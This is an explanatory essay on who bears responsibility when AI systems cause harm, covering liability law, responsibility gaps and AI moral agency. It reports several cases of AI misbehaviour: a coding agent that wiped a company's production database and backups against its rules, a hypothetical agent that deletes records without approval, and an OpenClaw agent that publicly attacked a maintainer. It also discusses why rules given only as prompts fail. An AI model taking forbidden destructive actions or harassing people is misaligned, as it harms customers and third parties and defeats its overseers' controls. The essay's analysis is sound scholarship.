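# Who is responsible for harms from AI systems, and whether the systems themselves can be

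## What it means to be responsible for harm from an AI system

Moral philosophy, liability law and AI policy all address who should be held responsible when an AI system contributes to a harm. The candidates are the company that trained the system, the company that deployed it, the person using it, the person harmed, and the system itself. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) identifies two features that distinguish such systems from ordinary tools. Nobody fully specifies how a machine-learning system should reach its goal, so its outputs are harder to predict than those of conventional software, and organisations increasingly delegate decisions to it.

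An invented case helps distinguish the meanings of "responsible". A storage company keeps business records for its customers and uses an AI agent to tidy its database. An AI agent is a system that uses tools to pursue a goal over many steps with little supervision. The storage company bought the agent from a software firm, which built it on a language model that a third company had trained. The agent's standing instructions forbid it to delete customer records without approval. An employee asks it to clear out duplicate entries, and it deletes every record belonging to one customer, a lettings agency. The agency has no copies, so it loses three years of tenancy files. The agent was able to delete the records because the storage company had given it a login that allowed deletion.

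Live Science's *I violated every principle I was given* reports a claim by Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies, that in April 2026 a coding agent wiped his firm's production database and its backups in nine seconds.

### Four questions behind one word

Someone who asks who is responsible for the lost tenancy files may want to know what caused the loss, who deserves blame for it, who must answer for it, or who must pay. Porter and colleagues use a similar list from the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart: causal responsibility, role-responsibility, legal liability and moral responsibility. Role-responsibility differs from the other three because it concerns what each party ought to be doing before anything goes wrong. It consists of the tasks and duties that come with a position, and later blame and liability depend on them.

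Causation is the least demanding of the four senses. Porter and colleagues suggest a test called NESS, under which something is a cause if it is a necessary element of a set of conditions that together sufficed for the outcome. In the record-deletion case, the employee's request, the model's misreading of it, the login that allowed deletion and the lack of any enforced approval step were together enough to wipe the records. Without the login's power to delete, the other three would not have been enough, so the login was a cause. By the same reasoning, so was each of the others. The test does not rank these causes, and it gives different results for different outcomes. The agency's failure to keep copies did not contribute to the deletion, but it was a cause of the permanent loss of the files. Two people who disagree about whether the agency is partly responsible may have different outcomes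 in mind.

None of this settles who is to blame, though people readily take it that way. Porter and colleagues cite NHS England guidance that advises investigators of patient safety incidents to avoid the word "cause" because readers strongly associate it with blame and liability.

*Responsible AI and Its Stakeholders* (2020) lists five conditions that writers on the subject have argued are necessary for blame: moral agency, causality, knowledge, freedom and wrongdoing. A moral agent is a being that can act for moral reasons and that others can fairly praise or blame. The AI agent plainly meets the causal condition, but on the dominant philosophical view it is not a moral agent. Porter and colleagues' reason is that AI systems cannot choose not to act as they do. The employee is a moral agent but may not meet the knowledge condition if nobody had warned her that the AI agent sometimes treats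 a whole account as a duplicate. If an engineer at the software firm had seen exactly that in testing and released the product anyway, much of the blame is his. If nobody had seen it or could reasonably have expected it, then perhaps nobody deserves blame for a serious loss, a situation philosophers call a responsibility gap.

Accountability is the duty to explain one's conduct to someone who can judge it and impose consequences, and a person can have this duty without being to blame. (Porter and colleagues use "moral accountability" differently, for deserving resentment or punishment.) For example, the Hong Kong Monetary Authority, as quoted in Solicitors Journal, wants the boards and senior managers of banks to appreciate that they "remain accountable for all AI-driven decisions". A director who did nothing wrong may still have to explain what happened. But blame and accountability do influence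 each other. *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023) describes a worry that AI systems could become "responsibility shields", because if people blame the machine, the humans behind it may escape the duty to explain themselves.

A party that did nothing blameworthy can also be liable. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, which issues guidance on how English law applies to new technology, published a legal statement on AI harms. *New tech old law part 2*, by the law firm Shoosmiths, describes one of the statement's examples, in which an NHS Trust buys an AI diagnostic tool from an outside developer. If a defect in the tool harms a patient, the Trust is still liable, because it cannot delegate its duty to protect the patient. The storage company may be similarly liable if it promised the agency in their contract to keep the files safe. It would pay first, then try to recover the money from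 the software firm under whatever terms the two had agreed.

So the AI agent can be one cause of a single deletion, while an engineer at the software firm is to blame for it, the storage company's directors have to explain it, and the storage company's insurer has to pay for it.

An AI agent cannot itself be made to pay for harm because it lacks legal personality, the status that allows a human or an entity such as a company to own property, owe duties and be sued. Solicitors Journal explains that liability presupposes this status in most jurisdictions. Some people propose granting it to AI agents, but the standard position among legal scholars is against doing so. Courts therefore rely on attribution, which means treating what a system did as the conduct of a person who must answer for it. Solicitors Journal gives the example of *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), in which trading software had made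 contracts at about 250 times the market rate with no human involved in the individual trades. Whether a mistake had undermined those contracts depended on somebody's state of mind, and a majority of the Singapore Court of Appeal looked to the programmer's state of mind when writing the program. That software was deterministic, meaning the same input always gave the same output. A programmer's state of mind is a much poorer guide to an agent whose outputs its builders cannot predict.

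### The chain of parties

Each party in the record-deletion case controlled something different.

| Party | In the record-deletion case | What it controls |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | The company that trained the language model | Training data, the behaviour it trains into the model, the terms on which others may use the model |
| Application builder | The software firm | The agent's standing instructions, the tools it can call, whether it has to stop for approval |
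| Deployer | The storage company | The agent's logins and tasks, staff oversight, backups |
| User | The employee | The request, and any check on the result |
| Victim | The lettings agency | Its own copies, and often nothing else |

In real cases, one party can hold several roles in the chain. In the PocketOS incident, Anthropic developed the model, and the application was Cursor, a coding agent. PocketOS was the deployer, the user and the first victim, and the car rental companies that relied on its software were victims further down the chain. Railway, the cloud provider that hosted the database, also belongs in the chain because the deletion ran through its systems.

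Often, one party has control over a risk while another has knowledge of it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a research review guided by over 100 experts (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), developers know what data they trained on and what safety problems arose during development, but they keep much of this to themselves. A deployer may therefore have to decide how much access to give an agent without knowing how often the model goes wrong. Developers can also lose control of a model by publishing its weights, the numbers that determine how it turns inputs into outputs. They cannot recall the weights, and others can remove the safeguards and run the model where nobody monitors it.

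With so many parties involved, responsibility tends to fall on the closest human operator. Porter and colleagues call this person a "liability sink" and say the reason is often that the operator is the easiest person to sue. In their example, an Uber test vehicle killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018. The safety driver had been negligent and pleaded guilty to endangerment, but she was the only one held criminally liable. Prosecutors did not charge Uber's self-driving unit, although investigators had documented engineering failures well.

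The employee who asked for the duplicates to be deleted is exposed in the same way. One of Porter and colleagues' criteria for a fair role-responsibility is that the person can carry it out. If the storage company's policy makes her responsible for checking every deletion, and the agent makes thousands in a minute, no one could perform that duty.

### Safeguards and where they sit

Safeguards, or guardrails, are measures meant to keep an AI system from causing harm. Bengio and colleagues group the technical ones by the stage at which they apply, and these stages roughly correspond to places in the chain.

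The model developer works on the model itself. It can filter dangerous material out of the training data and train the model towards answers that human raters prefer. It can also write attacks against the model and train it to resist them, which is called adversarial training.

Other safeguards operate while the system is running, and the application builder and the deployer have most of the control over them. They can screen the model's inputs and outputs, monitor how people use it, or require a human to approve certain actions. They can also put the agent in a sandbox, an environment that restricts what it can affect outside. A last group of safeguards, which includes watermarks and tools for detecting AI-generated content, helps people trace what systems have produced once it is in circulation.

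These safeguards all have known weaknesses. Users can get round a model's refusals by rephrasing a request or splitting it into harmless-looking steps, and one project that Bengio and colleagues cite collected over 60,000 successful attacks on leading models. People who approve a system's actions are prone to automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine more than it deserves. The usual remedy is defence-in-depth, which means using several independent layers so that when one fails, another can still prevent harm.

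The independence that definition requires is hard to achieve, as the PocketOS case shows. Crane said that two safeguards, Cursor's built-in rules and his own company's project rules, had failed at the same moment, as HotHardware's *Claude AI Agent Confesses to Wiping a Company's Entire Database* reports. Both were written instructions to the same model. Each worked only if the model followed it, so the second added little protection against a model that had disregarded the first. Crane concluded that system prompts, the standing instructions that a builder gives a model, are "advisory, not enforcing", as quoted in The Indian Express' *No warning, no confirmation*.

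Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously* describes the safeguards that were missing when an AI agent deleted PocketOS's data. The agent had found a digital key that was meant for a limited purpose but carried broad permissions. The host's system did not ask for confirmation before deleting, and the backups were on the same storage volume as the data. On this account, PocketOS or its host, Railway, could have prevented the loss with safeguards that did not depend on the model's behaviour.

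However, this account comes mostly from Crane, who was already consulting lawyers. The agent's much-quoted "confession", in which it listed the rules it had broken, is even weaker evidence. The model produced it when Crane asked for an explanation, and researchers cannot yet reliably explain why a model produced a given output, let alone trust the model's own explanation.

In the record-deletion case, the rule against deleting customer records without approval was an advisory safeguard. A login without permission to delete would have been an enforceable one, and the storage company could have set that up without help from the software firm or the model developer.

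### Whether existing law is up to it

Bengio and colleagues say it is uncertain whether existing liability rules suit general-purpose AI, which can perform a wide variety of tasks. Victims can already seek compensation under tort, criminal and contract law. But a harm may be hard to trace to a particular design choice, partly because companies do not fully disclose how they manage risk. Responsibility is also spread across model developers, application builders, deployers and users. Agents that work with less human oversight add to the uncertainty.

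Others take firmer positions but disagree about whether existing law is adequate. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) describes an emerging consensus that conventional liability rules are increasingly ill-suited to harms from autonomous and adaptive systems. According to the law firm Clyde & Co's summary, *The UK Jurisdictional Taskforce Legal Statement and European developments* (2026), the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce concluded that English law can already address AI harms through contract, negligence and product liability.

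These conclusions conflict less than they seem to. The taskforce asked whether the law can identify a liable party, and its answer covers only non-deliberate harms under the private law of England and Wales. A lettings agency could agree with the taskforce and still be unable to prove what went wrong inside a model it has never seen. The taskforce's statement is also non-binding, and relatively few cases have tested it in court.

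The storage company can reply to the lettings agency that the AI agent was instructed not to delete customer records without approval. It is an open question whether such a reply moves any responsibility from the company to the system. Porter and colleagues say that it cannot, because an AI system is neither a legal person nor a moral agent and so cannot take on the responsibility. That premise describes present systems, and someone could accept it but expect it to stop being true once there is AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches humans across most cognitive tasks) or superintelligence (AI that greatly exceeds humans). This raises the question of whether either term is precise enough to support a claim about who is responsible for what.

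## The argument that no one is responsible for what a learning system does

In the record-deletion case, the AI agent destroyed files that nobody had asked it to destroy. In 2004 Andreas Matthias, in *The responsibility gap*, argued that machines that learn can cause harm for which nobody is fairly responsible. He had lifts and robot pets in mind, but the argument applies to any system whose behaviour comes from training and not from rules that somebody wrote down. It has four steps:

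1. A person is fairly responsible for what a machine does only if they had control over it and could foresee what it would do.
2. The makers and operators of a learning system can neither control nor foresee its particular actions.
3. The machine is not a responsible agent either.
4. So nobody is responsible for those actions.

Matthias did not argue for step 3. He wrote that the gap concerns the human side of the relationship between people and machines, and that whether a machine could be a responsible agent is a separate question. He also treated moral and legal responsibility together, although some replies to him succeed for only one of them.

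### How makers lose control

Matthias thinks that with ordinary machines, control passes from maker to user through the operating manual. The user learns from the manual what the device will do, and so can decide how to act. Someone who burns down his house with a candle that worked normally is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle exploded.

Nobody can write such a manual for a machine that keeps learning. One of Matthias's examples is a lift system that adjusts itself to a building's traffic to cut waiting times. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and missing his meeting costs a lot of money. The manufacturer can reply that the system had changed its own settings since it left the factory, so nobody there could have predicted or prevented this wait.

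Builders have less control over systems that rely more on learning. A programmer who writes every line can inspect the program and correct it. The builder of a neural network can only test it, because nobody can tell from its weights what it has learned. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error. If it keeps learning this way while in use, its builder has to allow some mistakes, because the system improves by making them.

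Matthias considers having a human check the machine's work, but says this often defeats the purpose. He describes a program that diagnoses lung cancer in places with no experienced pathologist. If a pathologist were available to check each result, nobody would need the program. He also thinks society will not give up such machines, because simpler ones cannot do the same jobs.

Most current chatbots differ from the lift because their weights stay fixed after training. Their makers still can't foresee everything they will do, because nobody can test a model on every input. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (Hilbert 2026) puts the number of possible full-length prompts for GPT-4, a model from 2023, at a 1 followed by about 640,000 zeros.

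### Many hands

An older problem can leave no one responsible even when the system doesn't learn. When many people each contribute a little to a bad outcome, none of them may have done or known enough to deserve the blame. The political theorist Dennis Thompson described this "problem of many hands" among public officials in 1980. In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum listed it as one of four barriers to accountability for computer systems. The other three were treating harmful errors as unavoidable bugs, blaming the computer, and letting software owners profit while disclaiming liability.

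When AI agents delegate to one another, more parties contribute to the result, and some of them are companies that no human picked. In a post for the Berkeley Technology Law Journal, Anita Srinivasan describes one company's agent handing part of a task to a second company's agent, which then calls a third's. The harm may come from how the agents interact rather than from any single agent's output.

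Suppose the storage company's agent had worked this way, with one agent reporting that two accounts look alike, another treating that as confirmation that they are duplicates, and a third deleting what it is told to delete. Each does roughly what its builder intended, and the storage company may not know that the last two were involved. Srinivasan says that such handoffs typically go unrecorded, so a court would have no evidence for dividing the fault. Far more agents can also be involved. Jordi Weinstock of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, in Harvard Magazine's *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?*, imagines one agent spreading a task across thousands of specialised subagents.

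But being unable to find the responsible person doesn't mean that no such person exists. Much of the difficulty that delegation adds is in finding them. To address this, Srinivasan proposes a log of every handoff, a verifiable identity that links each agent to its developer, and rules for dividing liability among companies whose agents combined without human approval. A log wouldn't settle everything, since it might show that every company had behaved reasonably.

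### Replies to Matthias

Step 2 is hard to deny as long as it concerns particular actions. The weakness is in step 1, which assumes that a person must control and foresee the particular action to be responsible for the harm.

Foreseeing the kind of failure can be enough to make someone responsible for it. Hilbert compares a language model to a die with an enormous number of sides. If an ordinary die caused some damage whenever it rolled five sixes in a row, the chance of damage in five rolls would be (1/6)^5, or 1 in 7,776. If a million customers each rolled the die five times, the manufacturer should expect about 129 accidents. It could not predict which customers would have them, but it chose to sell a product that would cause them, and it could have warned customers or changed the design.

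A similar calculation works for a real product, ChatGPT. OpenAI has estimated that 0.07% of its weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Hilbert multiplies that by 900 million users to get 630,000 people a week. This figure doesn't measure how many people ChatGPT has harmed, but a company that knows the figure cannot claim that a conversation with a user in crisis was unforeseeable.

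Matthias anticipated this reply, and says in a footnote that a statistic about how lifts perform does not rule out errors, so it does not help assign responsibility. This seems too quick, because we regularly blame people for running a risk even when they had no idea who would be hurt. His own example also counts against him, because the lift's maker chose to minimise the overall waiting time. A system can do that by leaving one person stranded while everyone else moves faster. A competent engineer would know this, and the maker could have prevented it by setting a maximum wait.

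The reply depends on how broadly one describes the failure. Any machine can be expected to make mistakes sometimes, and if foreseeing that were enough, makers would be to blame for everything. But nobody could foresee that an agent would delete a lettings agency's tenancy files on a Tuesday. A useful description is general enough for a maker to have foreseen the failure and specific enough for the maker to have done something about it. Courts have their own tests for deciding how specific the description should be.

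A person can also be responsible for a harm because of an earlier choice. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car when it crashes, but he could control whether to drink and drive. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, apply this to a military commander who knowingly deploys an unpredictable system that then unlawfully kills civilians, and to a manager who puts a car on public roads knowing that nobody can sufficiently predict its behaviour. They are less sure about the engineers, who have less power over such decisions. Matthias concedes that the lift's maker might be responsible for selling it without proper warnings, but calls this "a different point". Even so, it is enough to block the conclusion that nobody is responsible for the harm.

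However, people deserve blame for the earlier choice only if it was a bad one. In a 2016 paper that Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss, the philosophers Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller point out that bridges sometimes collapse even though everyone took reasonable precautions. Society accepts that nobody is to blame for those collapses, and Simpson and Müller think it can accept the same for AI if the risks are as low as technology allows. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that some gaps of this kind are acceptable, but they object that nobody has yet settled what reasonable care means for systems like these, and that engineers should not settle it alone. So Matthias is partly right. Even when makers and operators are careful, a system can cause serious harm for which nobody deserves blame.

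A party can instead accept responsibility in advance. Matthias says that an operator who switches on an ordinary machine according to its specification signals that she accepts responsibility for the consequences. The storage company could do the same by promising the lettings agency that it will pay for anything its agents destroy. Such a promise creates a duty to pay and can create a duty to explain, but it cannot make the company blameworthy, because nobody comes to deserve blame just by agreeing to it. A promise is also worth little from someone with no power over the system, such as the employee who has to approve thousands of deletions a minute.

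Steps 2 and 3 are also in tension. IEET's *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap* observes that the gap depends on how autonomous the machine is. On one view it describes, a robot is strongly autonomous if it acts for its own reasons, in light of its own experience. Such a machine might well break the link to its makers, but it then starts to look like a responsible agent, which puts step 3 in doubt. If the machine is only unpredictable, step 3 is safe, but unpredictability alone does not excuse the people who released it.

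### Which gaps the replies close

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that Matthias identified only the culpability gap, which is one of four. *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (Danaher, 2016) describes another gap, a mismatch between people's desire for retribution and the absence of anyone who deserves it.

| Gap | What is missing | Example | What helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who deserves blame | A car crash that no individual could have predicted or prevented | An earlier careless choice, or a kind of failure that someone should have foreseen |
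| Moral accountability | Someone who can explain their own decision to others | A doctor who cannot tell a patient why the software gave its diagnosis | Accepting a duty to explain, if the person also has the knowledge to do it |
| Public accountability | A public body that can explain its decisions to citizens | An agency that relies on a private firm's system | A public duty to answer, accepted before the system goes into use |
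| Active responsibility | People who know their duty to prevent harm and are able and willing to meet it | Managers who consider only the technical benefits | Foreseeing kinds of failure and assigning duties early |
| Retribution | Someone who deserves punishment | A fatal accident after which the public wants a culprit | An earlier choice, but only if it was seriously wrong |

Compensation does not close most of these gaps. If the storage company's insurer pays the lettings agency, the agency may still have no explanation, and the engineers may have learned nothing. This is why Santoni de Sio and Mecacci warn against treating new liability rules as a complete answer. They are similarly cautious about explainable AI, meaning systems whose reasoning people can follow, because an explanation after an accident doesn't show that anyone could have prevented it.

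Danaher thinks the retribution gap is much harder to fill than the gaps in liability, and he seems right. A company can agree to pay for an accident that was not its fault, but it is unjust to punish someone who was not at fault. *Debunking (the) Retribution (Gap)* (2020) replies with a debunking argument against the desire for retribution. It tries to undermine the intuition that wrongdoers deserve to suffer by explaining where that intuition came from. Even if the argument succeeds, people may still want someone to punish, and there is a danger that they will pick a scapegoat.

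### Five layers of human choice

Hilbert, a communication scholar at the University of California, Davis, thinks that looking at how people build these systems resolves the puzzle. Machine learning needs an objective, a measure of success for the system to improve on, and a human always specifies it, directly or indirectly. He adds four more layers of choice. The first three are training, deployment and the user's instructions, which fall to the developer, the deployer and the user respectively. The fourth is a continuing duty of care on operators and users to notice and correct harm.

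At each layer, Hilbert asks whether the conduct was attributable to a particular party, whether it caused a foreseeable harm, and what share of the responsibility that party should bear. The more specifically a party intended the output, the more responsible it is. He believes the chain of intention would break only if a system could replace its objectives with goals not derived from any human input, which he says no existing system can do.

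This is a proposal, not a finding, and Hilbert discloses that he has given expert testimony in litigation over social media algorithms and AI. His claim about the chain is also easier to establish than it sounds, because human choices lie behind every bridge too, including those that collapse without anyone being at fault. The three questions matter more, because they separate the choices that deserve blame from those that merely came earlier.

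MyCity, the chatbot for business owners that New York City announced in October 2023, is a good case for Hilbert's method, though he does not discuss it. The Markup's *NYC's AI Chatbot Tells Businesses to Break the Law* (2024) found that the Microsoft-powered chatbot was telling employers they could take workers' tips and landlords they could discriminate by source of income, but nobody at City Hall had written those answers.

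Developers usually train a language model to predict the next word and then to give answers that people rate highly. Neither objective is the same as stating New York law correctly, so fluent mistakes about the law were a foreseeable kind of failure. But whoever set the objectives had no particular intention about tips or tenants, so choosing them is a weak ground for blame on Hilbert's scale.

Better training might have made invented answers rarer. But the mistakes concerned local rules, and the city already had the right information. Quartz pointed out that the city's own website explains its 2008 ban on discriminating against tenants by lawful source of income. This suggests that the main fault was in how the city used the model.

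**Deployment.** The city chose the chatbot's subject and audience, put it on the official website and promoted it as a "one-stop shop", according to Brooklyn Eagle's *NYC's AI chatbot was caught telling businesses to break the law* (2024). It also labelled the chatbot a beta product, warned of risks and told users to double-check the answers, according to a spokesperson in TechRadar's *A New York business chatbot is sending out some particularly bad information*. Those warnings matter, but a business owner who has to check every answer against the law gains very little from a tool meant to explain it. The chatbot also made errors on basic questions that the city could have tested before launch.

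An owner who asks a chatbot whether she may take a share of her workers' tips has not tricked or misused it. She may be careless if she ignores the warning, and she would still owe the workers their money. The workers lose out, and they may never have seen the chatbot.

**Care after deployment.** The case against the city is strongest here. Once The Markup published its findings in March 2024, the city knew of specific wrong answers, so the case no longer depended on whether it could have foreseen them. Mayor Eric Adams admitted that the chatbot was "wrong in some areas" but left it online, and The Markup (2024) reported his view that it needed real-world experience to improve. The computer scientist Julia Stoyanovich called this "reckless and irresponsible", as quoted in NYU Tandon's *NYC's AI chatbot was caught telling businesses to break the law*. In January 2026 Adams's successor, Zohran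 Mamdani, said he would shut the chatbot down, according to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026). He called it unusable and said that ending it would help close a budget gap.

So Matthias's argument gives the city at most a partial excuse for the first few months and none for what followed. Hilbert's method does not determine how to divide the remaining responsibility between the city and its suppliers. The division would depend on facts such as what Microsoft told the city about error rates, and the case never reached a court, as Harvard Magazine notes.

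### Can accountability be impossible?

In *No One to Blame*, Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026) take nearly the opposite view to Hilbert's. They argue that some arrangements of people, systems and institutions make accountability unachievable regardless of effort, because no one is available who can answer for what happened. They call this "constitutive unaccountability". They drew their list of conditions from 15 published papers and 27 interviews with AI professionals.

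| Condition | What it means | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Actor network dynamics | Responsibility spreads over teams, firms and subagents, or a powerful firm escapes the rules | Named owners and records of handoffs |
| Sanction incapacity | The law cannot sue, fine or jail the party at the centre of the claim | Directing the claim at a human or a company |
| Regulatory gap | The rules are unclear, or the people building AI do not know them | Clearer rules and training |
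| Systemic ambiguity | Nobody can explain an output or trace it to a decision | Logging and disclosure, in part |
| Moral incapacity | The AI system cannot understand or experience consequences | Nothing, for present systems |
| Temporal rationalisation | The system acts faster than people can oversee it, or records and expertise decay | Approval steps and maintenance |
| Accountability displacement | People pass blame on, defer to the machine, treat it as a person or hold responsibility without power | Limits on disclaimers and real authority for whoever is in charge |
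| Ideological rationalisation | People describe AI as inevitable or too complex to govern | Public argument |
| Economic-driven prioritisation | Speed and profit come before accountability | Penalties larger than the gains |

Most of these are obstacles that somebody could remove, and Nguyen and colleagues largely accept this. They place the conditions on a scale and count only those that come from missing capacities, such as an AI system's inability to feel remorse, as conceptually impossible to overcome. But these missing capacities only rule out holding the machine to account, not its makers and operators. The phrase "regardless of effort" is also weaker than it looks, because it refers to effort that leaves the arrangement as it is. If the arrangement includes no accountable person, nobody can find one without changing it.

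Nguyen and colleagues test the framework on OpenClaw, open-source software for running AI agents. One OpenClaw agent offered a code change to matplotlib, a popular Python library, and published a personal attack on the volunteer maintainer who rejected it. The agent used a human-seeming identity, and for over a week nobody could identify the person running it. The researchers found that the case met 17 of their 20 more detailed conditions. Some of those conditions hold for every present AI system, since none is a legal or natural person or can learn from punishment as a person does. The researchers acknowledge that they picked an unusually autonomous system.

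Hilbert's layers, however, point to two people in the same incident whose choices one could fairly question. One wrote OpenClaw's default template, which tells the agent that it is "becoming someone". The other, the operator, set the agent running and left it unsupervised. So there was someone to blame, but the maintainer had no way to find the operator and hold him accountable.

Hilbert himself acknowledges practical problems of this sort: dividing responsibility along a supply chain, proving fault inside an opaque model, dealing with changes after release, and getting a remedy without years of litigation. To this extent his view is compatible with that of Nguyen and colleagues, because a person can be responsible for a harm even when no one can hold them to account. Weinstock proposes that agents carry a digital dog tag that identifies the owner and states what the agent may do. If the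 OpenClaw agent had carried one, the maintainer would have known on the first day whom to complain to.

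## Whether an AI system can itself be responsible

Matthias held that a learning machine is not a responsible agent. If he was wrong, the lettings agency could blame the AI agent itself for its lost files, even if every human in the chain had been careful. The moral question of whether an AI system can deserve blame can have a different answer from the legal question of whether anyone should be able to sue it. People sue companies, which have no minds, and the law counts newborn babies as persons although nobody blames them for anything.

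### What moral agency requires

List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, sets three conditions for holding an entity responsible. It must be able to judge its choices right or wrong and act on those judgements, have the information it needs to judge them, and control which option it takes. These conditions demand more than what he calls intentional agency, which requires only something like beliefs, something like goals, and the ability to act on them. A fox is an intentional agent, but nobody can persuade it that taking hens is wrong. Other philosophers add that a responsible agent must be able to answer for what it did and be affected by sanctions.

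Current AI agents fit the description of intentional agents well. In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) told one to build a small web service with a login, then sabotaged its work with missing components, permission errors and corrupted settings. In fifty trials it never swapped its goal for an easier one, and when one approach failed it nearly always tried another. Under the worst sabotage it sometimes changed programming language. The experiment covered only one kind of task, and the experimenters set the goal, but it is hard to describe the agent's behaviour without saying that it was trying to do something.

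Control is harder to judge. Porter and colleagues deny that AI systems can choose not to act as they do. If they mean only that a system's output follows from its weights and input, their objection may also rule out control in people, whose choices may follow from the state of their brains in a similar way. Many philosophers ask instead whether the agent would have acted differently if given a good reason. An AI agent that stops deleting when someone tells it that two accounts belong to different customers has a little of this kind of control.

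The hardest condition is grasping moral reasons. A chatbot can explain, often very well, why it is wrong to destroy someone's records, and developers try to train models to act on such reasons. Weinstock, interviewed in the Harvard Gazette's *Is that bot a Pomeranian or a wolf* (2026), cites as an example the constitution for Anthropic's model Claude, which he describes as an attempt to impart a baseline morality. He and two colleagues gave feedback on the constitution.

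But List's condition requires the judgement to make a difference to the conduct. The agent that wiped PocketOS's database could list the rules it had broken, but it had still broken them. People also break rules they can state, and we blame them for it. But when a person says "I knew it was wrong", we usually have good grounds to think they knew at the time. A language model may produce the same sentence only because it is a likely reply to the question. List wrote in 2021 that there was still a big gap between intentional and moral agency. Systems have since become much better at talking about ethics, which may be the least important part of that gap.

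The same problem affects the ability to answer. List borrows the philosopher Philip Pettit's word "conversable" for agents that can give reasons and be challenged with them. Current chatbots pass a crude version of this test, but it is unclear what their answers commit them to. If the employee who requested the deletion says she will be more careful, she remembers saying it and her colleagues can hold her to it. The AI agent may start its next task with no trace of the conversation, so its promise won't affect what it does unless somebody stores the promise or edits the agent's instructions.

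### Punishment and suffering

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer robots*, asks who would be responsible for a war crime committed by an autonomous weapon. He excuses the programmers for much the same reason as Matthias does, and compares them to parents, who do not answer for children who have left their care. Nor is the commanding officer responsible, if the weapon really chooses its own targets. That leaves the machine, and he rules it out as follows:

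1. To hold something responsible is to treat it as a proper object of punishment or reward.
2. So we must at least be able to imagine punishing it.
3. Punishment requires suffering, and the suffering has to matter morally. If we later found that the machine was innocent, we would have to feel that we had seriously wronged it.
4. No machine in existence or in development can suffer like that.

A machine that could suffer like that would also defeat its own purpose. Armies want such weapons so that fewer soldiers die, but destroying one that could suffer would be as bad as a soldier's death.

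Sparrow compares autonomous weapons with child soldiers, who act on their own but cannot fully grasp the moral meaning of what they do. The comparison fits present AI agents quite well. But it does little to support his view that nobody is responsible, because most of us think whoever sends children into battle is responsible for much of what follows.

Step 3 is the most doubtful, because courts fine companies even though companies feel nothing. Sparrow could reply that companies are never to blame, or that their shareholders and managers suffer instead. List avoids the problem because he doesn't include feeling among his three conditions. He does think an entity needs consciousness, or at least the potential for it, to matter for its own sake, but he treats that as a separate issue. On his view, a future AI system could deserve blame without being able to suffer from it.

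This combination is odd because if nothing we did to a system could wrong it, then blaming it unfairly would do it no injustice, and it is hard to say what blaming it fairly would add. Sparrow's requirement may be too strict, but it captures something that List's conditions leave out.

Sanctions also work by changing behaviour, and this works rather well on machines. In reinforcement learning, a low score makes the behaviour that earned it less common. But this is closer to repair than to punishment, since a developer would retrain a faulty model whether or not it deserved to be punished. It is also unclear what to sanction. The storage company's agent consists of a model that many other businesses may use, one firm's standing instructions and a set of logins. Deleting the model would affect all those businesses, while deleting the instructions would leave in place the model that misread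 the request.

### Agents without minds

Floridi and Sanders (2004) argue in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* that we can call a machine a moral agent without asking whether it has a mind. They first choose a level of abstraction, the set of features to observe. At that level, something is an agent if it responds to its surroundings, can change its state without outside prompting, and can change the rules by which its state changes. They then set a threshold on the observed features, and call an agent morally good if all its actions respect the threshold and evil if any action violates it.

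For the storage company's agent, we could count the customer records it deletes without approval and set the threshold at zero. By that standard, the agent is evil. This verdict gives us a reason to take the agent out of service, even though it sounds absurd to call a database tool evil. Whether the system counts as an agent at all depends on the level we choose. If we look only at the model's fixed weights, it is not an agent because it cannot change its own rules, but it may be one if we include the notes it keeps from earlier tasks.

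Floridi and Sanders call a system accountable if it is the source of a good or evil act. Accountability in this sense involves no duty to explain, and they separate it from responsibility. This separation makes their view easier to accept but less useful to a victim. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (2008) objects that they have not properly explored whether an agent that changes its own program could free its designer from responsibility. Their threshold cannot settle this, because an agent can be evil in their sense while the engineer who released it is to blame in the ordinary sense.

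The philosopher David Gunkel doubts that any list of properties will settle which entities have moral status. In *Robot Rights* (2018), he explores the idea that moral status depends on how we relate to an entity rather than on its properties. He has also compared three responses to the responsibility gap: treating machines strictly as tools, building machines that are moral agents, and spreading responsibility across networks of people and machines. Gunkel is right that societies decide this. But a company can design software so that people relate to it as a person, for example by giving it a friendly voice, and doing so should not let the company escape blame.

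### The likeness to corporations

List's case for AI responsibility starts from companies. Economists explain what firms do by the firms' aims and beliefs. List argues that these explanations are indispensable, so we should provisionally accept that some organised groups are agents in their own right. Individual members answer for the group's actions only to the extent that they carried them out, authorised them or designed the organisation. Their shares may add up to less than full responsibility for the wrong, but if the company itself is responsible, it can bear the rest.

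List thinks the same holds for AI systems, which can run with even less human participation than a company. A designer or owner is responsible for what they did, but this may be less responsibility than we would assign to a person who had done what the system did. List does not infer from this that the system is responsible, because it would first have to meet the three conditions. For example, a hurricane can cause enormous damage with little human fault, but nobody blames the hurricane.

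A well-organised company meets the conditions for responsibility, in List's view, because it has ways of judging what is permissible and acting on that judgement, such as an ethics committee or a compliance department. The likeness between companies and AI systems is weakest here, because humans do the company's moral reasoning. List replies that only the capacity of the company as a whole matters, and that an AI system might get that capacity by some other mechanism. That may be so, but the example of companies shows only that a responsible agent need not be a single human, and leaves open whether an agent with no humans in it can be responsible.

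List therefore proposes that regulators permit autonomous AI in high-stakes settings only if the system is fit to bear responsibility itself or its legal representatives take on full responsibility. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability* replies that requiring moral AI is too onerous, because it is technically difficult and there are other ways to check a system's quality. It adds that agreements to transfer responsibility plausibly fill gaps only where there are independent grounds for holding a group responsible. That seems right about blame but not about a duty to pay, so the legal question can have a different answer.

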